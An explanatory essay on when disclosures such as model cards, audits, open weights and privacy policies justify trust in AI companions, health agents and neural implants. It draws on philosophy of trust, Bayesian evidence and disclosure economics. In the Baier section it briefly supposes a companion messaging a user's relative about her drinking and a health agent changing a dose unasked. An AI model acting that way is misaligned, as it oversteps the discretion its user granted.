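# What Disclosure Justifies Trust in AI Companions, Health Agents and Neural Interfaces

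## AI in private life, and when trust in it is warranted

Intimate AI refers to AI systems that act on a person's confidences, health or nervous system. It includes companion chatbots, which people talk to much as they would to a friend; health agents, which read medical records and recommend or prescribe treatment; and neural interfaces, which record signals from the nervous system and sometimes send current back into it. These systems collect information that users would share with very few people, but users can see almost nothing of how the systems work or where the information goes.

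Most users therefore depend on disclosure, meaning any information about a system that its maker or a third party releases, true or not. Examples include privacy policies, published source code, auditors' certificates and developers' own test reports. Some disclosures allow verification, which means checking a claim in a way that would probably expose it if it were false. With others, users can only decide whether to believe the claim. Users can also ignore disclosure and accept a system for its results, as most people accept aspirin. To choose sensibly among these options, users need some idea of what they could lose and of how well-placed trust differs from trust that happens not to cause harm.

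### Three systems and their lasting harms

A companion chatbot may keep notes on what its user has told it over a year of conversations, such as a debt, an affair or a relapse into drinking. The notes make it better company because the user doesn't have to repeat their history every evening. They also make it dangerous, because if a spouse or an employer reads them, deleting the file won't make that person forget. The companion can also do harm through its influence. It may encourage its user to quit a job or stop seeing a friend, and some of these decisions can't be reversed. At the extreme, a bad reply to a suicidal user may contribute to a death.

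A health agent reads its user's diagnoses, laboratory results and current prescriptions, then recommends a treatment or, where the law allows, prescribes one. Many of its mistakes can be corrected, as when a pharmacist catches a wrong dose or the patient stops taking a pill that causes a rash. Others may do permanent harm, as when a drug damages the kidneys or false reassurance about a lump delays surgery until it is too late to work. A leak is also worse here than in banking, because a medical history can't be replaced the way a card number can.

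Neural interfaces vary the most of the three. One that only records might let a paralysed person move a cursor. One that also stimulates might interrupt seizures or quiet a tremor, but at the wrong setting it might cause a seizure or shift the user's mood. Placing electrodes inside the skull requires surgery, which risks bleeding and infection, and removing the device requires a second operation, whereas a user can delete a companion app.

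### What the user depends on

Alglave (2026) concludes in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* that trust may have less to do with the model alone than with the architecture of the whole system. The paper gives the example of a grandmother who renews her passport through an AI agent and has to answer the doorbell halfway through. One component looks up which photographs the passport office accepts, another saves her place in the form while she is at the door, and others fill in and file the application. A language model proposes the next steps, and the system around it does the rest, partly on her phone and partly on distant machines.

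When a user types a confession to an AI companion, server software receives the message and fetches earlier notes from storage. It adds the company's standing instructions, such as to be cheerful or to mention the premium plan, and sends everything to the model. The model's weights, which are numerical parameters fixed by training, determine the reply. All of this runs on chips in a data centre, and a company decides who else may see the data.

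Different disclosures cover different parts of that chain. A model card is a developer's own document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Open weights are published parameters that others can run and study. An audit is an examination by someone other than the developer, against stated criteria. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement identifying the software loaded on a machine.

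| Layer | What it settles for the user | Disclosure that can reach it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Who may read, sell or hand over the data | Privacy policy; audit of the company's practices | Conduct after the auditor leaves |
| Stored data | What the system keeps, and for how long | Audit of data handling | Copies outside the audit's scope |
| Instructions to the model | How the model treats the user | Publication of the instructions | Whether the live service uses that text |
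| Model weights | The reply, recommendation or stimulation setting | Model card; open weights | Whether the service runs those weights, and where the data goes |
| Server software | The path of each message | Published source code | Whether the server runs that code |
| Hardware | Which software runs, and who can read its memory | Attestation | Whether that software is any good |

A researcher with an AI companion's open weights can test how the model answers a thousand suicidal messages, but the tests won't show whether the company sells transcripts. Attestation might give good reason to think that a health agent's server runs exactly the approved program, but that program could still recommend the wrong drug. An implant's hardware layer includes electrodes and a battery inside the body, which no statement about a server covers.

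Written documentation also has gaps. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) compares the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI with the standard documents that developers could publish, such as model cards. It lists no document for several of the requirements, including fallback plans, human oversight and making an AI system identifiable as non-human. The last requirement matters for AI companions.

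### Reliance and trust

Philosophers who write about trust usually distinguish it from reliance, a distinction that comes largely from the moral philosopher Annette Baier. Her *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) considers shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of their local shop. They may have to keep buying there, and they may rely on the new security guards, or on the shopkeeper's concern for profit, to keep the food safe. Trust, for Baier, is reliance specifically on another person's good will. Someone who trusts accepts being vulnerable to ill will that is possible but that they do not expect. Trust can also be betrayed. Kant's neighbours, who relied on his regular habits to set their clocks, would have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but not betrayed.

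Baier treats trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with some valued thing and leaves the other some discretion in looking after it. That discretion is limited, so a babysitter who paints the nursery purple has overstepped, even if he meant well. Someone who confides her troubles to a friend has handed over, in Baier's words, "knowledge of my affairs, not their management". An AI companion that messaged its user's sister about the user's drinking would overstep in the same way, as would a health agent that changed a dose when the patient had only asked what a blood test meant. Yet Baier also allows the friend some judgement about when to share a confidence, and a user in danger might want the companion to have that too, so the unspoken limits on discretion are least clear when the stakes are highest.

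Baier's paper also proposes a moral test, under which a trust relationship is bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew of that reliance. Love and professional pride usually survive such knowledge, while ignorance and gullibility do not. A companion company that keeps its customers only because they don't know that staff read the chats fails the test, even if no chat ever leaks. Baier warns, however, that trust is "a fragile plant" that may die when people inspect its roots, even healthy ones, and she thinks it may be wiser to apply the test only where some distrust already exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who trusts a colleague to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car all the way, which no longer looks like trust.

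This is a serious worry about marriages and friendships, but it applies much less to companies. A customer loses little by giup unexamined confidence in a vendor, and an expert, auditor or regulator can verify the vendor's claims instead (delegated checking), which leaves the user free to get on with the conversation. AI companions are a harder case because feeling at ease with them is part of what users want.

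Katherine Hawley distinguishes trust from reliance by commitment rather than good will. In her definition, which Tallant (2017) quotes in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, the person who trusts thinks that the other is committed to some action and counts on them to honour that commitment. In one of her examples, a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers. If the colleague brings less one day, the other person has no complaint. But if the two had talked over the next day's lunch and come to count on it together, an apology would be in order. Where there is no commitment, as between two armed strangers in a lawless desert, Hawley thinks that neither trust nor distrust is appropriate.

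Hawley's account suits commercial products better than Baier's does, because a corporation's commitments are fairly easy to identify, while it is hard to say what its good will would be. If an AI companion's terms of service reserve the right to sell transcripts, a user who hopes the company won't sell them is gambling. Advertising may complicate this, because Hawley counts implicit commitments, and a firm that markets its product as a private confidant has arguably made one, regardless of the small print.

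Tallant corrects Hawley's definition of distrust, which is believing that someone has made a commitment but not relying on them to keep it. A shopper may be sure that an online retailer will deliver by Christmas and still buy from a local store to support it. Tallant therefore adds that the refusal to rely must come from doubt that the other party would keep the commitment. This matters when refusals are used to measure distrust, because a patient who turns down a brain implant out of fear of surgery may have complete confidence in its maker.

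### Machines and the people behind them

On either account, a machine seems to be the wrong kind of thing to trust. A bookshelf has no good will and makes no commitments, and nobody feels betrayed when it falls. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people can trust only things with wills and can only rely on machinery. She counts firms and government bodies as having wills, and she leaves room for artificial agents. If she is right, people who say they trust today's AI companions or implants are, strictly speaking, only relying on them.

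The usual reply is that people trust those responsible for the machine rather than the machine itself. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) describes a "duality of trust" in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) sorts the literature by what people trust: the technology, the organisation behind it, and the surrounding structures, such as laws and sanctions that deter misconduct. A patient may know nothing about the company that built her health agent and still use it calmly because she believes a regulator would have stopped a dangerous one.

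Hawley herself made this reply harder to give in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), where she doubts that anyone needs the notion of trusting an organisation, as opposed to relying on it. She compares an organisation's statement to a reading from a complex machine. The designers, operators and maintainers answer for its accuracy, but no individual need be asserting its content. People can still resent those individuals for a false statement, even without knowing who they are, just as a householder can resent whoever wrote graffiti on the front door. The public can also demand that its institutions be reliable without crediting them with a virtue.

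Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, answers that organisations do choose their words and can mislead with them. In Bennett's example, a resident of a town whose water a factory may be polluting can believe the company's public statements, read the evidence it has given the regulator, or have the waste water tested. Only the first relies on the company's word alone, and it exposes the resident to deliberate deception in a way that testing the water does not. Bennett concedes that anger at a corporation may differ from anger at a person, and bases the case for trusting groups on their commitments and their ability to act on them.

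The example applies almost unchanged to intimate AI. Believing a privacy policy is like believing the factory's press office, reading a developer's test results is like reading its filings, and running the published weights oneself is closer to sampling the water. Users need evidence about the company's conduct whether they trust it, strictly speaking, or only rely on it. The distinction matters more for assigning blame. Duenser and Douglas warn that treating an AI system as an agent with intentions can hide its developers' responsibility, and a company whose companion has hurt someone has good reason to let people blame the companion.

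### Risk, contracts and warrant

Jacovi and his co-authors apply the word "trust" to AI itself because people attribute intentions to these systems, whether or not they should. By their definition, a person trusts an AI model to keep a contract if the person perceives it as able to do so and accepts vulnerability to its actions. A contract is any specific behaviour that the user counts on, stated or implied, such as "my chats are not sold".

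Trust requires the user to see that some outcome is unwelcome and could actually happen. This definition rules out experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, since they lose nothing if the model is wrong. More strangely, it implies that a companion user who has never wondered where her chats go does not trust the company with them, because she perceives no risk. Baier, who allows for unconscious trust, would say that she does. Baier's usage is more natural, and the user would surely feel betrayed by a leak. But the stricter definition is useful because it distinguishes accepting a risk from merely being exposed to one, and she has not accepted this risk until somebody tells her that the chats are stored and could leak.

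The reason for insisting on contracts is that an accuracy score alone doesn't show a user when to believe a model. Two models may each be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. One guesses at random, while the other is right on one recognisable kind of case and wrong on another, and an explanation of its behaviour reveals the pattern. A user can trust the second model, within limits, because she can tell when it is likely to be right. Similarly, a health agent that handles common adult prescriptions well but children's doses badly is useful to someone who knows this. Trust should be assessed task by task, because a user may have excellent grounds for trusting an agent to spot drug interactions and none for trusting it to keep her records from an insurer.

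Jacovi and Miller call a model trustworthy if it is capable of keeping the contract. That is roughly enough for contracts about advice, but not for contracts about confidentiality, because a company that is able to keep chats private may still sell them. They set this problem aside because they see trust in a developer as trust between people, to which they say their notion of warrant does not apply. That exclusion doesn't work for intimate AI, because half of what users worry about is the developer. A workable definition has to cover the whole system, including the company, and require it to be both able and disposed to keep the contract.

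Warranted trust is trust that exists because the system is trustworthy and would disappear if the system were not. Because this definition is causal, the authors propose testing it by experiment. Researchers would measure how much people trust a system, change how trustworthy it really is, for instance by handicapping it or secretly replacing it with something infallible, and then measure trust again. How much trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, as when a patient avoids a health agent because it really is bad at her disease, and the authors count that as a good outcome.

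Trustworthiness can produce trust in two ways. One is intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing how a system reaches its decisions and finding that its reasoning matches one's own idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. A patient gains a little intrinsic trust when she sees that the health agent took her penicillin allergy into account. She gains none from a clear account of how the agent adjusts drugs for an irregular heartbeat if she does not know what a sensible adjustment looks like. Hardly any users know what sensible decisions look like in the control program of a brain implant.

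That leaves extrinsic trust, which comes from outward behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. It can rest on an expert's opinion, on performance in real use, or on a purpose-built test. It has been described as essentially trust in the evaluation. The test cases therefore have to resemble the cases the user will bring, conditions must not have changed since the test, and the score has to measure whether the system fulfils the contract in question. A health agent that did well on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's. A user who relies on an expert's opinion also has to trust the expert, who normally has nothing at stake in the outcome.

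Users have no way to observe whether some contracts are kept. A companion gives the same reply to a confession whether or not the company sells the transcript. Jacovi and Miller note that testing whether people can predict a system's individual outputs provides no information about privacy contracts. A year of satisfying conversations, though evidence of their quality, is almost no evidence that they are kept confidential.

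### Luck and charm

A user of an AI companion might trust the company not to sell her chats because the app's icon has a padlock on it. If the company is scrupulous and never sells them, her trust succeeds on the performance account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Carter. On that account, trust succeeds when the other party does as entrusted. Her trust is still unwarranted, because she would trust a careless company just as much if its app had the same padlock. She would have lost nothing so far, but she would choose her next app the same way, whether or not the company behind it was careful.

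A second user is more careful and reads an audit certificate. The auditor is competent but, because of a clerical error, examined a test server instead of the live one. The live server is also sound. This user's trust is also unwarranted, because the auditor would have issued the same certificate even if the live server had been leaking data. It would be harsh to call him irrational, though. Warrant depends on the actual causal chain between the system and the trust, and a sensible user may be unable to see a break in it. Whether he was reasonable to accept the certificate is a separate question of probability.

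The padlock case also shows that the definition is somewhat loose. It requires only that a change in the system's trustworthiness could, in theory, change the user's trust. Read loosely, this admits almost any trust. Even the padlock user would stop trusting the company if it printed her chats on billboards. The requirement has to concern the breaches she actually fears, and it has to specify how soon her trust would respond. If the company quietly sells transcripts and she finds out three years later, her trust does respond to the facts, but too late to help. For irreversible harms, the test should be whether trust would fall before the damage is done.

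The paper's example of unwarranted trust is trust based on an attractive interface. Rich developers can afford both good models and good design, so the two tend to go together, but neither produces the other. Someone who trusts a model because of its design will keep trusting it if the model gets worse. The paper cites an experiment by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly improving their accuracy. If good design and good models do go together, design is some evidence of quality, but it is poor evidence, and it gets poorer as good design gets cheaper and careless developers can afford it too.

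The test gives a less obvious result for the companion, because charm is part of the product. Imagined as a test case, the companion gets a warmer voice while the model, the servers and the company stay the same. If the contract is to comfort the user, the voice may make the system better at fulfilling it, in which case some of the added trust is warranted. But the voice does not affect whether the chats stay private. If it also makes the user more willing to believe the privacy policy, that added trust is unwarranted, even if the policy is true.

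## How strongly a disclosure counts as evidence, and how much evidence is enough

How far a maker's documents should change a user's mind about an AI companion, a health agent or an implant depends mostly on how often bad makers publish the same thing. How sure she needs to be before accepting the product depends on what she stands to gain and lose. The figures in the worked examples below are illustrative and do not describe any real product.

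### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a companion's maker will keep its contract not to sell her chats. The maker then publishes a model card. To judge how strongly the card counts as evidence, she needs to know how often trustworthy makers publish such cards and how often untrustworthy ones do. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second. If 95% of trustworthy makers and 80% of untrustworthy makers publish a card, the ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19.

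Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is simplest in terms of odds. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. Her starting probability of 0.6 means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying by the card's likelihood ratio of 1.19 gives 1.78, or a probability of about 0.64, so the card has raised her probability only slightly.

Suppose she sees a passed audit instead of a card, and that 90% of trustworthy makers would pass it but only 30% of the others would. The ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 4.5 and the probability to about 0.82. The audit is stronger evidence than the card only because fewer of the other makers would pass it, since trustworthy makers are slightly less likely to pass the audit than to publish a card.

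If good and bad makers publish a document equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the document should not change anyone's mind about the maker, however long and accurate it is. It can't support warranted trust either, because a bad maker would have been just as likely to publish it. The ratio depends on the document's content as well as its type. Any maker can publish a model card, but a careless one is less likely to publish a card that describes how its model failed with suicidal users.

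A claim can also be too vague to be evidence. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) call a claim verifiable if evidence can bear on whether it is true, which requires the claim to be precise enough to turn out false. They list typical claims by AI developers, including promises to follow stated rules on data use and to act in line with society's interests. An investigator could catch a company breaking the first promise, but hardly anything would count as breaking the second, so a bad company can make it as easily as a good one.

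The starting probability matters as well. After the same audit, a user who began at 0.3 should be at about 0.56, while one who began at 0.8 should be at about 0.92. They can disagree about whether to use the product even if both read the audit correctly. A user who is unsure of her starting probability can try several, and if her decision changes within the range she finds plausible, she needs better evidence.

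### Signals that cost bad makers more

A bad maker will usually produce any evidence that is worth its cost, so evidence works best when it is expensive for bad makers to produce. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) analyzed this problem for employers, who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education doesn't change either group's worth, but y units of education cost the first group y and the second y/2, counting effort as well as money.

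The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level y* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − y*, so he won't study if y* is more than 1. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − y*/2, so she will study if y* is less than 2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, which confirms the employer's belief that education indicates productivity. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and education would not indicate productivity.

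Writing a model card costs an honest company and a dishonest one about the same, so it does little to tell them apart. Letting outside investigators inspect live servers without notice is stronger evidence, because it would inconvenience a company with nothing to hide but could ruin one that sells transcripts. A promise to pay every user whose chats leak would also cost a careless company more, and it would reduce the user's loss. But such promises are rare where customers can't judge the quality of what they received. Dranove and Jin (2010) note in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economic research, that warranties for hospital care are almost unheard of. A user whose secret leaks may be unable to show which of a dozen companies leaked it.

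Spence also points out that a signal can work for one trait and not for another. Publishing a model's weights might embarrass a company whose model is poor, but a company that sells transcripts can publish them as easily as one that doesn't. Some seals appeal more to less trustworthy companies, so the ratio falls below 1 and the seal is evidence against trusting the company.

In Spence's market, employers learn how good their workers are after hiring them, and they correct their beliefs about education before hiring again. Users of a health agent learn something similar when a treatment works or fails. Companion users learn almost nothing about whether their conversations stay confidential, so they could trust a worthless privacy badge for years. Companies might still keep their promises to protect their reputations, since they sell to the same customers every month, whereas Spence's job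 seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. But a breach hurts a company's reputation only if people discover it.

### What silence reveals

A company's silence may also be evidence. Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that buyers should take a seller's silence as a sign of the worst quality, and Paul Milgrom made the same argument that year. For example, five companion makers might deserve scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for their data handling, and each might be able to prove its score for free. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average, 3, so the makers with 4 and 5 gain by disclosing their scores. The average among the silent makers then drops to 2, so the maker with 3 gains by disclosing. The maker with 2 then does the same, and only the worst has no reason to disclose. Economists call this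 unravelling. If it worked for intimate AI, users could refuse any product whose maker kept quiet about something important, and there would be little need for laws that force disclosure.

The argument requires sellers to tell the truth. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* states that antifraud law has to be strong enough to confine sellers to truthful disclosures. Milgrom's later review, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), likewise treats sellers as supplying information that buyers can verify. Intimate AI often fails this condition. Lying about privacy may be illegal, but if nobody outside the company can inspect the servers, a bad maker can say "we never read your chats" just as a good one can. It has little fear of being caught, and so little reason to stay silent.

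Dranove and Jin list eight further premises, and most of them are shaky here too:

- **Quality has a single dimension.** A companion can be kind to suicidal users and careless with their data. A maker that says nothing about data storage may be excellent at everything else, and it can fill the gap with good news on other subjects.
- **Sellers know their own quality.** No maker of a new implant knows what ten years of stimulation will do to a user's mood. When some sellers really don't know, those with bad results can hide among them. A duty to disclose may make this worse, because a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects.
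- **Disclosure is free.** Audits cost money, and published code may help attackers. When disclosure is costly, only sellers above some level of quality find it worthwhile, so a small developer of a decent health agent may stay silent for lack of funds.
- **Sellers don't react to one another.** Two dominant firms may both keep quiet because comparable scores would push them into a price war.
- **Buyers will pay for any improvement.** Some users would not give up a pleasant feature, or pay a dollar more, for a stricter limit on who can read their chats.
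- **Buyers all want the same thing.** One companion user wants it to remember everything and another wants it to forget. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that uncertainty about an audience's preferences can itself lead people to stay silent, since any disclosure might put off part of the audience.
- **Buyers know the range of quality on offer.** Hardly anyone knows how common careless companion makers are. One maker's frankness might also scare customers away from the whole category, which is how Dranove and Jin explain why no cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful than others.
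- **Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.** Patients may go on assuming that their own hospital is above average when it publishes nothing.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the last premise in a laboratory experiment that removed most of the other problems. In each of 45 rounds, a computer gave one player a whole number from 1 to 5. That player could report it truthfully or say nothing, and a second player then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second when it was more accurate. The 212 students switched roles at random. In the first role, they reported a 4 or a 5 more than 97% of the time, a 3 about 89% of the time, a 2 about 41% of the time and a 1 only 6% of the time. When the first player said nothing, the number averaged 1.58 but the guess averaged 2.02. Players holding a 2 therefore had little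 reason to reveal it, and unravelling stalled near the bottom of the scale.

The paper emphasizes the failure, but the experiment also shows how much silence can reveal when lying is impossible. A player with a 1 was about forty times as likely to stay silent as a player with a 4 or a 5. The guessers allowed for this difference, but not enough. Telling them the average of the reported numbers made no difference. Telling them how often players had reported and withheld each number improved their guesses. Revealing the true number after every round also helped, and brought play close to full unravelling. Users of AI companions rarely get such feedback.

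The likelihood ratio gives a more modest rule than "assume the worst". In the model card example, 5% of trustworthy makers and 20% of untrustworthy ones publish no card, so a missing card has a ratio of 0.25 and lowers the user's probability that the maker is trustworthy from 0.6 to about 0.27. A missing card is much stronger evidence than a published one because nearly every trustworthy maker has a card. The reverse holds for a disclosure that is still rare. If 10% of trustworthy makers and 2% of untrustworthy ones let outsiders inspect their servers, the probability rises to about 0.88 for a maker that does and falls only to about 0.58 for one that doesn't. Even the best sellers sometimes disclose nothing, as in a study by Bederson and colleagues, cited by Bond and Zeng, in which the top-rated restaurants didn't post their hygiene ratings, while restaurants somewhat below them did so to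 stand out from worse ones.

### Evidence that shares a source

Multiplying likelihood ratios is only valid when the pieces of evidence are independent, given what the maker is like. Two independent audits, each with a ratio of 3, would take the user from 0.6 to about 0.93. But if the second auditor works from logs that the company supplied to the first, and would therefore pass any company that the first had passed, the second certificate adds nothing and she should stay at 0.82, where the first audit left her. The right ratio for each new piece of evidence is how much more often good makers would produce it than bad ones, among makers that have already produced the earlier pieces. A model card, an auditor who read the model card and a journalist who interviewed the auditor may amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

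Selective publication weakens the evidence in a similar way. Dranove and Jin report a theoretical result by Skreta and Veldkamp that ratings can mislead systematically even if every agency's ratings are unbiased, because sellers shop around and show buyers only the ratings they like. In the running example, a bad maker has a 30% chance of passing one audit. If it can try three independent auditors and publish only a pass, its chance of getting at least one pass rises to about 66%. A good maker will almost always get at least one, so the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5 and the user's probability from 0.82 to 0.70. The certificate looks the same in both cases, so she needs to know how many audits the company commissioned to interpret it.

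### How sure is sure enough

Let B be what the user gains from accepting a system whose maker keeps the contract, and L what she loses if the maker breaks it, both compared with refusing. If p is the probability that the maker keeps it, accepting is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average and refusing is worth nothing. Accepting is better when pB exceeds (1 − p)L, which happens when

p > L/(B + L).

If the benefit is 1 and the loss is 9, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. The audit raised the user's confidence only to 0.82, so she should refuse. If the loss falls to 3, the threshold falls to 3/4, or 0.75, and the same audit is enough. Brundage and colleagues cite the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition of trust, which has the same form. On his definition, we trust someone when we think they are likely enough to act beneficially, or at least harmlessly, that we would consider cooperating with them.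 The formula adds a way to calculate how likely is enough.

Limits on harm can therefore stand in for evidence, because they lower L without revealing anything new about the maker. A user can give a companion a false name. A clinic can have a pharmacist approve each drug a health agent recommends. An engineer can build a stimulator whose circuit physically can't deliver more than a safe current.

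Such limits may reduce the benefit as well as the loss. A companion that forgets every conversation, for example, is worse company. If the benefit falls to 0.5 while the loss falls to 3, the threshold is about 0.86, and the audit is again too weak. Some limits, unlike a false name, also depend on the maker keeping a promise. A company that would sell transcripts might ignore its promise to delete them after a week, so the promise is least reliable when the user needs it.

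*Reasons*, a 2002 paper on argumentation, makes the general point that the strength of evidence required depends on the purposes behind the reasoning. In the formula, the threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit, so it stays the same if both become ten times as large. High stakes alone therefore don't call for more evidence, although people often say they do. A brain implant that might end a patient's daily seizures has very high stakes on both sides, yet she may reasonably accept it on weaker evidence than she would demand of a mood-tracking headband that offers her almost nothing and sends recordings of her brain activity to a stranger.

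### Accepting without believing

The formula doesn't require the user to believe outright that the system is safe. The philosopher Cohen distinguishes belief, which is involuntary and comes in degrees, from acceptance, which is voluntary and all-or-nothing. A patient can decide to take the pill her health agent recommends even though she can't decide to feel 95% sure of the agent. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, adds that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context but not in another, and that this need not be pretence.

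This fits intimate AI well. A user with a 0.82 degree of belief that her companion is confidential might accept that it is when rehearsing a job interview, where a leak would embarrass her slightly, but not when talking about her affair. She is not being inconsistent, even though her degree of belief is the same in both conversations. Because what she accepts depends on the purpose, a company should not ask her for a single blanket consent.

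Accepting claims one at a time can commit a person to a combined claim that is too improbable to accept, a risk that degrees of belief don't carry. On Cohen's account, people who accept several claims are also committed to accepting what they see follows from them, whereas belief carries no such commitment. Suppose a user gives each of six claims about a health agent a probability of 0.95: that the company is honest, the stored data is secure, the instructions are sensible, the model is sound, the server runs the right code and the hardware is genuine. She may reasonably accept each claim on its own. If the claims are independent, however, the probability that all six are true is only about 0.74, which is below even the lower threshold of 0.75. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power deal with this problem by writing out the whole argument for safety, which Brundage and colleagues recommend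 as a model for AI. They state a main claim, divide it into smaller ones and link each to its evidence, so that a reviewer can see how many things have to be true at once.

### Irreversible harm and poor alternatives

If the user can leave without harm, she can accept a system on trial and gather the missing evidence by using it. She can't do this with surgery, or with a confession that has already reached someone else's server. Irreversibility makes L larger, but it also gives the user a reason to wait that the threshold doesn't include.

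Suppose the loss is 3, one audit has raised the user's confidence in the maker to 0.82, and a second, independent audit is due next month. She is above the threshold of 0.75, so accepting now is worth about 0.27 on average. Waiting, and accepting only if the maker passes again, is worth about 0.57, because the second audit will catch most bad makers before they can hurt her. Waiting is therefore better unless a month's delay would lose her more than 0.30. If she could try the system in the meantime with no risk of lasting harm, she would have no reason to wait. So when the possible harm is irreversible, she should consider whether better evidence is coming soon, even if she is already above the threshold.

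For some people, waiting or refusing is harmful. A patient in a town without a doctor may get no treatment if she turns the health agent down. Suppose refusing does her 2 units of harm. Compared with refusing, using the agent now means a gain of 3 instead of 1 if it works, and a loss of 7 instead of 9 if it fails. Her threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the single audit is enough. If refusing does her 3 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.6, the probability she started with, so even the weak evidence from a model card would be enough.

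She accepted the agent because her alternatives are bad, so her decision is neither reckless nor evidence in the maker's favour. Even a million users like her would be little evidence that the agent is any good. Because she will accept it with hardly any evidence, the maker also has less incentive to provide more. The case for a regulator to demand evidence is therefore strongest where users are most willing to go without it. Better alternatives would help too. If a clinic opened in her town, she would be in a better position to ask for a second audit.

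## Whether users can understand and use what they are told

A likelihood ratio shows how far a disclosure should change a user's mind, but a disclosure she never reads or can't follow won't change it at all. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that publishing information is not enough. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing note she wrote with the banker James Bardrick, argues that transparency only puts content in the public domain, where people short of time or knowledge often can't make sense of it. O'Neill wants people to place both trust and mistrust well, by judging whether others are honest, competent and reliable, rather than simply to trust more. Bernie Madoff's clients trusted him for almost two decades while he took billions of dollars from them.

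### O'Neill's four tests

O'Neill sat on the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), which sets four requirements for scientific data. People must be able to find the data (accessible), understand it (intelligible), judge its reliability and its producers' competence (assessable), and use it themselves (usable). In his slides, *Trustworthy Algorithms*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter credits these tests to O'Neill and applies them to algorithms.

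An AI companion's privacy policy is usually accessible, because the sign-up page links to it. It is less intelligible than it looks, because a reader can't tell from a plain sentence like "We may share information with partners to improve our services" whether an advertiser will see what she wrote about her affair. The policy is usable if it helps her choose between two companions, but often she can only agree or go without. It is least assessable, since the text contains no evidence that the company keeps its promises, and a shorter, easier-to-read version would be just as hard to check.

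Anyone can download published source code, but only programmers can follow it, and a large program might take a team weeks to read. Programmers can use and assess code far more easily than a policy, because they can run the program, type in a made-up confession and watch where the message goes. But they can't tell from the code alone whether the company's server runs the same program.

So the result of each test depends on the reader. The Royal Society admits that this is awkward for science, whose principle is to take nobody's word for anything. An immunologist may understand little cosmology, and most citizens have to rely on their judgment of scientific practice rather than of the evidence itself. Preparing data for non-specialists also takes far more work than preparing it for colleagues.

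Publication can make information worse. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), quotes O'Neill's warning that head teachers and employers may write bland, uninformative references if they know the public will see them. Nguyen also worries that experts who must justify themselves to outsiders will make only decisions that outsiders can understand. A safety team that had to publish all its notes on a health agent might stop writing down its doubts. For some records, giving a regulator confidential access may produce more honest information than publishing them.

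### Seeing a system and governing it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) raises a broader objection and lists ten limits of transparency. Observing a system doesn't always lead to understanding it, and understanding it doesn't always give people the power to govern it, though those who call for transparency tend to assume both. Google's engineers had complete access to the company's photo software but still couldn't say exactly which fault made it label Black people as gorillas. Critics have described the trade in personal data in detail, yet data brokers have survived the publicity, because exposure only restrains those it can hurt. A company can also hide a damaging record by releasing it among a huge number of harmless ones.

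Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions around the code as well as the code itself. If a user discovers that her companion is instructed to promote the premium plan whenever she sounds lonely, she understands the problem, but to change anything she needs a rival product to switch to or an authority that can order the company to stop.

The paper's argument works well against the idea that openness is sufficient, but less well against narrower claims. For example, a programmer who finds that an app sends every message to an advertising firm has learned something definite without understanding the whole system. Part of the paper also rests on a pragmatist theory of truth, but readers can reject that theory and still accept the paper's practical examples.

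### Terms that people don't read

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy would have taken about 30 minutes to read and its terms of service about 15. About 74% of the students skipped the policy by choosing a quick way to join, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone had to open the terms, where they spent an average of 51 seconds, and half left within 14 seconds. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. About 93% of the students agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

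In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), the same researchers repeated the study with 500 Americans aged 50 and over and found similar behavior. Of these participants, 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, yet in a Pew Research Center survey published in 2019, 65% of people over 50 said that they read such policies. In the repeat study, 91.4% accepted a privacy policy that let NameDrop switch on their camera or microphone at any time, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or other spare organ.

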